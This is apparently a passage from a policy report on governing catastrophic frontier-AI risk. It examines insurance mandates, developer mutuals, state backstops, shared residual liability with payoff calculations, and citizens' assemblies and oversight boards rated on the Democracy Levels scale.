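Nuclear insurers had to set prices with very little data. By the 1970s they were estimating one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, whereas the latest government report had estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides liability cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums based on the findings.

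Cyber insurance is a closer precedent because the technology also changes quickly, but it is less encouraging because it suggests that insurers can profit without making their customers safer. Insurers have priced it well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion, but claims across the cyber market still came to only 32.4% of premiums. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff nevertheless concluded that cyber insurers had largely failed as regulators, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recounts. Insurers competed on price, checked their customers' security superficially and reimbursed ransom payments, which may have encouraged more attacks.

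Trout also finds that insurers do badly with dangers they have not thought about. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. He suggests requiring insurers to work through possible AI disasters, since even a very uncertain estimate is better than overlooking a danger.

### What insurers offered and excluded in 2026

Most insurers spent 2026 reducing their exposure to AI. CSIS, an American think tank, reports that by April state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. More than 60 groups of insurers filed such requests. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current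 plans to use it. In July, Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard policy wording for American insurers, confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

Some specialist insurers, by contrast, offered cover for AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June, and Munich Re pays out if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. The largest of these policies offered up to about $50 million per customer. OpenAI had reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million by late 2025, equal to 0.03% of the harm in the release case.

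One reason for insurers to avoid catastrophic AI risk is that they have no useful history of losses. Past AI failures have cost companies from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. Insurers also struggle to see how their customers use AI. The insurer Mosaic called the technology too much of a "black box", according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

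Losses could also arrive at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will almost never pay more than $200 million. If the losses all come from a single fault in a model that every business uses, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

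The third constraint is insurers' capital. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry does not yet have enough to cover the companies that supply frontier models. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow as one did for cyberattacks. They may be right about chatbots that give bad advice, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and its policies still mostly limit or exclude catastrophes.

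### What a mandate and a mutual would change

Trout concludes that insurance could do a great deal for frontier AI, but only if governments design the requirement carefully. A law that made thousands of businesses buy $100 million policies for all kinds of AI harm would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes or hardly consider them. He would instead require the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, and would need a strong credit rating. Developers could not use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because they provide no independent check.

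Ordinary insurers would probably not sell policies that large. The insurers Trout consulted might charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover, but would probably not cover much more than $500 million. He therefore proposes that developers form a mutual insurer. It could borrow their engineers, pay for safety research that benefits all of them, and return any surplus to them. If developers refused, the government could make insurers cover them jointly, at a higher price.

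In the release case, the premium on a $2 billion policy would not persuade a developer to wait. Waiting would lower the insurer's expected loss from $20 million to $2 million, so an accurate premium would fall by only $18 million, while waiting can cost the developer $3 billion. Insurance and the developer's own assets would together have to cover about $333 billion for premiums alone to change its decision.

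An insurer could make the developer wait by refusing cover, but a commercial insurer might not do so. At 6% of the sum insured, the premium would be $120 million, six times the expected loss, so the insurer would profit from covering a model that nobody should release. Its main reason to insist on safeguards would be to avoid claims from smaller disasters, which are more likely and which its policy could cover in full.

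A mutual insurer owned by both developers has a better reason to refuse cover. If each developer could lose $200 billion, both prefer waiting together to releasing together, and they could make six months of work before release a condition of cover. The mutual would then enforce an agreement that neither developer would otherwise keep. American law exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust rules, but the exemption does not extend to boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a competitor. A court might also decide that a rule about release dates has too little to do with insurance to be exempt.

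Investors could supply more capital through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose value if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sponsor such bonds for AI risks. Investors, like insurers, would have difficulty estimating these risks.

### A state backstop

A government could cover losses that private insurers cannot. CSIS recommends preparing such a backstop but waiting for better data on losses before activating it. It favours layered cover like that of the Price-Anderson nuclear scheme. An industry report whose contributors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests about $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the government covering losses above that.

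It matters a great deal whether developers remain liable for harm above what the industry fund covers. Capping each developer's liability at $20 billion would undo an agreement to wait, because each would count only 2% of the harm in the release case. Other large liability shields would also undo the agreement.

Trout (2024) proposes giving developers more reason to take care by requiring those that train models above a certain threshold to join a government programme and pay a fee based on the risk they create. They would have to pay even if they thought the danger exaggerated. In the release case, a developer with $200 billion in assets leaves up to $800 billion unpaid, so its fee would be $8 billion if it released now and $0.8 billion if it waited. Waiting would save it $7.2 billion in fees, far more than the $1.2 billion it gains by releasing early, so it would wait whatever its rival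 did.

The government's estimate need not be accurate for this to work. When a developer waits, the fee has to fall by only slightly more than $1.2 billion, about a sixth of the correct amount. A fee based only on the size of a model would not fall at all, so developers would have no reason to wait. Trout also points out that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either, so the financial case for such a programme applies only to disasters that leave a functioning state behind.

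### Making developers pay for their rivals' disasters

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer cannot pay the full damages from a catastrophe, the other developers must pay the remainder, each in proportion to its own riskiness. American states already use a similar arrangement for insurance companies, under which, when one fails, its surviving competitors help to pay its customers.

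In the release case, this raises the amount victims can collect from $200 billion to $400 billion. A developer now expects to pay $2 billion for its rival's failure if the rival releases immediately and $0.2 billion if the rival waits. Its expected liability is therefore $1.8 billion lower when its rival waits, which gives it a reason to check that the rival's safeguards are real. Subtracting these costs and each developer's own expected liability gives the following payoffs.

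| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | $3.6 billion each | A loses $0.2 billion, B gets $4.8 billion |
| **A releases** | A gets $4.8 billion, B loses $0.2 billion | $1 billion each |

Each developer still gets $1.2 billion more by releasing, whatever the other does. Sharing liability changes only what a developer pays for its rival's choice, so both still release.

Shared liability makes an agreement to wait more valuable. Waiting together is worth $2.6 billion more to each developer than releasing together, compared with $0.8 billion under separate liability. If the developers face the same choice with every new model and can see what the other did, each will wait if it values the next round at least 32% as much as the present one, down from 60% under separate liability. Poorer developers would also want an agreement, because sharing liability halves the amount each of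 the two developers must have before they prefer waiting together, which is about $111 billion under separate liability.

Friedman expects developers to act on this shared interest by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, or by giving one another tools that keep AI systems under control. Today, a developer has little reason to pay for such a tool if its competitors can copy it, but under shared liability it would benefit when they do. Friedman points out in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that many of America's largest law firms jointly own mutual insurers while competing for the same clients.

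With two developers, it makes no difference how the costs that the responsible developer can't cover are divided, because the other developer owes all of them. With three or more, the method matters, provided the others can afford those costs. Suppose three developers have $200 billion each, and one causes a disaster that costs $310 billion. It pays its $200 billion, and the other two split the remaining $110 billion in proportion to the risk their models carry. If those risks are 1% and 0.1%, they pay $100 billion and $10 billion. If the risks were equal, each would pay $55 billion.

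Waiting then reduces a developer's share of the cost of its rivals' accidents. With the same earnings as in the release case, the gain from releasing early falls from $1.2 billion to $0.3 billion if both rivals have released, but only to $1.11 billion if both have waited. This weakens the incentive to release early but does not remove it.

Even this benefit depends on measuring risk properly. Friedman suggests a formula that includes computing power, the number of parameters in the model (its adjustable values) and revenue from AI, much as a federal agency calculates what banks must pay for deposit insurance. But six months of work on safeguards may leave computing power and parameter count unchanged, so a careful developer could owe as much as a careless one. The formula would have to include an independent assessment of safeguards.

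Sharing liability could also encourage recklessness if rivals paid too soon. Friedman's simplest solution is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before its rivals pay. He would consider exceptions, such as for a developer close to a major safety breakthrough, and might treat its rivals' payments as loans. But if an exception meant that a developer had to pay only the first $100 billion itself, its gain from releasing early would rise from $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion.

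### The six questions

| Question | Compulsory insurance from a mutual | Government programme with risk-based fees | Shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The legislature requires cover, but developers own the insurer | The legislature | The legislature |
| What can it see? | Whatever it demands as a condition of cover | Whatever the law lets officials demand | Only what rivals agree to show one another |
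| What can it stop? | Any activity that the law forbids without insurance | Nothing, unless developers must pay before they proceed | Nothing |
| Whom does it bind? | Developers covered by the mandate | Developers whose models exceed the training threshold | The developers named by law |
| What happens to liability after approval? | The developer stays liable, and the insurer pays part | It depends on whether the law caps liability | The developer pays first, then its rivals |
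| Who can overrule it? | Courts and insurance regulators, who mainly check solvency | Courts and the legislature | Courts, on who owes what |

None of these arrangements works unless victims can win in court. Friedman accepts that if courts rarely held developers liable, developers would have little reason to fear one another's failures.

### Premiums, collusion and the cost to careful developers

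Sceptics object that premiums for AI disasters would be guesses. Trout replies that government agencies would have to guess too, and that testers can attack an AI model cheaply, whereas nobody can stress-test a working reactor that way. Insurers can also require safeguards that they know help, even if they don't know exactly how much. Even a premium based only on a company's size makes rapid expansion more expensive. These are good replies for ordinary accidents, but an insurer may never discover that it guessed wrong about very rare ones. If it covered ten models that each carried a 1% risk, it would have a 90% chance of never paying a claim, so it could charge too little and still look successful.

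Shared liability could also lead competitors to cooperate too closely. Friedman thinks that genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive an antitrust case, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Developers would need one if they agreed to delay releases. A mutual insurer could employ its own inspectors so that rivals did not see one another's secrets. Another danger is that every developer would want the company responsible for the harm to win in court, since the others would pay if it lost. Trout cites a study that found little sign that insurers influenced American efforts to limit lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s, but a few rich developers might lobby more effectively.

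Shared liability could ruin a developer that did nothing wrong. In the release case, a developer that waits while its rival releases expects to lose $0.2 billion overall, so it would do better to leave the market to its less careful rival. A limit on each contribution, like the one in the nuclear scheme, would prevent this. But if a developer could owe no more than $20 billion for its rival's disaster, victims could collect only $220 billion, and the developer's financial incentive to monitor its rival would fall from $1.8 billion to $0.18 billion.

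New companies might also be unable to afford the premiums or bear the risk of paying for a much larger company's mistake. Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a company's activity. That is fair when smaller companies create smaller risks, but a start-up with one very dangerous model should not get a lower requirement for being small. A public subsidy for its safety work would help it compete without lowering the standard.

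### Payment does not amount to consent

Shared liability would reduce the unpaid part of a $1 trillion disaster from $800 billion to $600 billion. Even full payment would not give a developer the right to run the risk. Money cannot compensate the dead, and paying survivors does not mean they agreed to the risk.

Even with shared liability, the two developers would choose the level of risk that suited them. Another six months of work would cost each $0.5 billion but save each only $0.36 billion, so they would agree to stop after the first six months. An insurer refuses risks that are unprofitable to cover, which may not be the ones the public finds unacceptable.

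A state backstop has a better claim to authority because elected representatives would vote to accept part of the cost. But Tran questions why public money should support the risks of a private technology that, unlike vaccines and renewable energy, does not clearly provide a public good. The legislature would have to answer that question on behalf of its own taxpayers, and it could not do so on behalf of victims abroad. The legislature could also set the highest level of risk that insurers may cover and leave them to judge whether a model exceeds it.

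## Citizens' assemblies and oversight boards

A legislature can limit the risk that insurers, verifiers or regulators may accept, but few voters choose a representative for their views on whether a 0.1% chance of disaster is acceptable. It could instead ask a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who study an issue before voting on it, to choose the limit. A developer can hand some of its own decisions to an oversight board, a standing panel of outsiders whose rulings it promises to follow.

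### How an assembly reaches a decision

Climate Assembly UK, which six committees of the House of Commons commissioned, followed the usual procedure. The organisers wrote to 30,000 households, and 1,748 people replied that they could take part. A computer picked 110 of them at random, within quotas that made the group resemble the population in traits such as age, education, region and concern about climate change. Over six weekends in 2020, the members heard from experts and campaigners, questioned them, and discussed the answers in small groups with trained facilitators. They then voted on recommendations by secret ballot.

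The lottery stops organisers from choosing members who will agree with them. The quotas correct for some differences between volunteers and everyone else, but people willing to give up six weekends are probably unusual in ways that no quota covers. The briefing is easier to manipulate, because whoever picks the speakers can steer the vote, so organisers often ask outsiders to check the materials for balance.

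Ireland has the best-known record of using citizens' assemblies. Its assemblies recommended legalising same-sex marriage and ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved both changes in referendums. *How to Make AI*, by One Project, a group that campaigns for public control of AI, credits the assemblies with breaking decades of political deadlock.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals that 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland drew up in November 2025. The Center says the proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control.

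### The Democracy Levels scale

Assemblies differ most in how much power they have. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) measures this on a scale of Democracy Levels from L0 to L5. The table applies the scale to one question, the highest acceptable chance that a model will cause a $1 trillion disaster.

| Level | What the public process does | Applied to the release limit |
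|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The developer picks the limit |
| L1 | Informs the decision | An assembly recommends more caution, and the developer decides what that means |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | An assembly sets 0.01%, and the developer applies it unless its board uses a published veto procedure |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The developer cannot release a model above 0.01% |
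| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set event occurs | A new assembly reviews the limit each time a developer rates a model Critical |
| L5 | Also decides when and how the public decides | Public bodies that check one another control when assemblies meet and what they may settle |

Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level is not always better, because a developer could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants were poorly informed or unrepresentative. They think the moral case for handing over power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who cannot reasonably avoid its effects, and the stakes justify the cost of consulting them. One of their examples is safety thresholds for releasing models.

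### What developers have tried

Meta has run the largest experiments. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Landemore, reports that nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment on Meta's virtual-reality platform in 2022. Two further Community Forums, in 2023 and 2024, covered generative AI. Landemore reports more than 1,000 participants in each, while Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* counts 1,500 across two forums on chatbots and agents.

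Democracy Technologies reported that one forum asked what principles should guide chatbots when they advise and interact with people. Participants generally accepted a range of uses as long as companies kept people properly informed. The Behavioural Insights Team, which designed the third forum with Meta's sponsorship, concluded that such exercises produce usable recommendations. But Meta decided what to do with the recommendations, so Ovadya and colleagues place the forums at L1.

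Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, went a little further. Anthropic staff merged and reworded principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on, then trained a research model on them. That model was less biased than the standard one in some areas. Anthropic later used one of the resulting principles to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues describe the experiment as a move from L0 towards L1, because Anthropic had not set a rule in advance for accepting or rejecting the public's proposals.

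Anthropic has since consulted far more people without giving them more power. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. The users answered separately, and people who never use Claude were not included. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, written by a small internal team. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Expert review can improve a document, but it is still L0 on the Democracy Levels scale.

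In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to build ways of consulting the public. The grants paid for prototypes and transferred no decision-making power, so they also rank at L0. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

Its successor gathered opinions on OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants agreed about 80% of the time with an OpenAI model that ranked the same answers according to the Spec, though this figure partly depends on how the model interpreted the Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism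 of conspiracy theories. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. In this L1 exercise, OpenAI never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in an exercise shared by six companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring users to approve an action before the agent completed it. The lab planned a larger forum with more companies for 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first six.

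Most of these exercises asked how AI should behave. None let the public decide whether a company should train or release a model.

### Meta's Oversight Board and Google's advisory council

Meta gave outsiders much more power, but over a narrow subject. Its Oversight Board decides whether particular posts on its platforms should stay up. Meta put $130 million into an independent trust for the board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. It therefore cannot take that money back after an unwelcome ruling, though it can decline to provide more. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it select the other original members. The board now selects new members, and the trustees formally appoint them.

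The Oversight Board has made more than 200 decisions that bound Meta, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* by two board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026). The board has also made more than 300 broader policy recommendations, which Meta may refuse. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of these in whole or in part, though some of the concessions could be quite small.

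Ovadya and colleagues rate the Oversight Board's rulings on Meta posts at L4 and its policy advice at L1, and note that the board was not designed to represent the public. The lower rating matters because the largest decisions are usually about policy. When Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the board could only criticise the company afterwards for acting hastily. An AI board with the same powers might overrule Claude's refusal to answer a question but have no say over the release of Claude's successor.

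Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to copy the board's independence. They propose an AI board with irrevocable funding and members from around the world who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. The board would publish reasons for its decisions, and the company would respond publicly even to advice it rejects. The board would also apply standards that the company cannot change for convenience, such as human-rights law. Yoshino and Lemos belong to the institution they are praising, but most of these features would make any board harder to ignore.

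They contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission. Its governing agreement is secret and its trustees serve one-year terms. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that the trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. But the seven co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this route in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The trust chooses directors but does not rule on releases.

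In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to discuss the ethics of its AI work at four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned, and Google disbanded the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. Google had picked every member, given the council no power and kept the right to abolish it at will. Choosing members by lottery would have protected Google from the charge of favouring James, though a lottery could easily have selected people who shared her views.

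### What an assembly could decide about a model

In the release case, experts would tell an assembly that six months of work reduces the risk to 0.1%, and that another six would reduce it to 0.01% but cost each developer $0.5 billion. Members could then decide whether the second delay is worthwhile, how much extra weight a trillion-dollar loss deserves, and which benefits to customers should count, all of which are value judgments.

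The members could not check whether the risk was really 0.1%, because that takes testers with years of training and access to the model. A large group of strangers also could not safely study unrepaired software flaws, but it could set a limit without knowing how an attack works. The way experts describe the risk could still sway the vote. An expected loss of $1 billion sounds much milder than a one in a thousand chance of losing $1 trillion, so the briefing should include both.

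Assemblies are also too slow for emergencies and for most launches. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, while Climate Assembly UK took several months. An assembly could instead agree in advance on emergency rules for officials, such as how long they may suspend a model and whom they must consult, and later review whether they followed them. ENISA could have cited such a rule when Anthropic withdrew its access to Mythos.

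### Public relations and public authority

Critics suspect companies of using public consultation to look accountable while changing little. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes warnings that online participation can engage people without giving them influence when institutions do not commit to acting on their input. Governments can also fail to follow through. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. The convention's members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

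The record mostly supports the critics, since nothing developers have tried with AI is clearly above L1. Defenders can rightly say that early trials taught companies how to run such exercises, but that excuse gets weaker each year. A developer could give a better answer by publishing its veto procedure before an assembly meets, so that it could still refuse the result but would have to do so publicly.

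It is harder to explain how a few hundred people chosen by lot could accept a risk for everyone else, since the public didn't elect them and can't vote them out. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* bases their legitimacy on how closely they resemble the population, and on using the media to show the public how people like themselves reached their conclusions. Resemblance does make the result informative about what the public would think after studying the question. If 60% of the public would then favour a strict limit, fewer than half the members of a randomly chosen assembly of 100 would favour it only about 2% of the time, or about 7% of the time in an assembly of 40.

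But a person does not consent to a risk just because someone of the same age and education has accepted it. The Irish assemblies avoided this difficulty by leaving the final decision to voters. An AI assembly could likewise submit its proposed risk limit to a legislature or a referendum. It would then be a good way to prepare a decision for those with the authority to make it.

Some scholars doubt that ordinary people reason as well as deliberative theory requires. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that advocates of deliberation idealise citizens who calmly set their interests aside. Legislators also fall short of that ideal, and they have to raise money for the next election.

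People in other countries would still have no say in a national assembly. Landemore proposes a global consultation through the companies' own chatbots, followed by online deliberation and eventually a global assembly. She admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, but notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. She expects the result to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments find embarrassing to violate. Such pressure could take effect too slowly to protect people from a model due for release next month.

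### One assembly for several developers

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that a global assembly could help developers slow down together. They compare the race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone prefers to cooperate unless they expect others not to, so players need only assurance that the others will cooperate. They doubt that evaluators who work for a developer and apply its own risk limits could reassure its rivals.

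In the release case, suppose both developers promise to obey one assembly, which sets the limit at 0.01% and so makes them wait a full year. If each has $200 billion in assets, each gets about $3.5 billion when both wait, compared with $3 billion when both release now. Both would therefore accept the assembly's limit if the alternative were a race. But a developer that broke its promise while its rival waited would get at least $5 billion. Assuring each developer that the other will wait would therefore not be enough, because a developer certain of that would gain most by breaking its promise.

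The assembly could bring the game closer to a stag hunt if customers punished developers that broke its limit. Government purchasing could do the same. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans, chosen at random for two-year terms, who would train for three months and then select three model constitutions. Developers would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. If the council also set a release limit, a developer would wait only if those contracts added more than about $1.5 billion to its earnings. In 2025 the Defense Department gave four leading developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, so purchasing alone would probably be too weak.

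A joint promise to obey the assembly could also violate antitrust law. A law that made the limit compulsory would avoid both problems.

| Question | Assembly whose limit has legal force | Forum run for a developer | Board like Meta's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The legislature | The developer | The developer |
| What can it see? | Expert briefings and risk estimates | What the organisers present | Files on the cases it reviews |
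| What can it stop? | Releases above its limit, through a regulator | Nothing | Only what the developer has agreed to let it stop |
| Whom does it bind? | Every developer the law covers | Nobody | One developer |
| What happens to liability after approval? | The statute decides | No change | No change, though its findings may become evidence |
| Who can overrule it? | The legislature and courts | The developer | Nobody on binding cases, but the developer can stop funding it |

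None of these bodies could pay victims, so developers should remain liable even for models that meet the limit. A public limit might still help a careful developer in court. Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies that had put their own price on safety. They might be more forgiving of a company that had followed a limit chosen by people like themselves, though nobody appears to have tested this.
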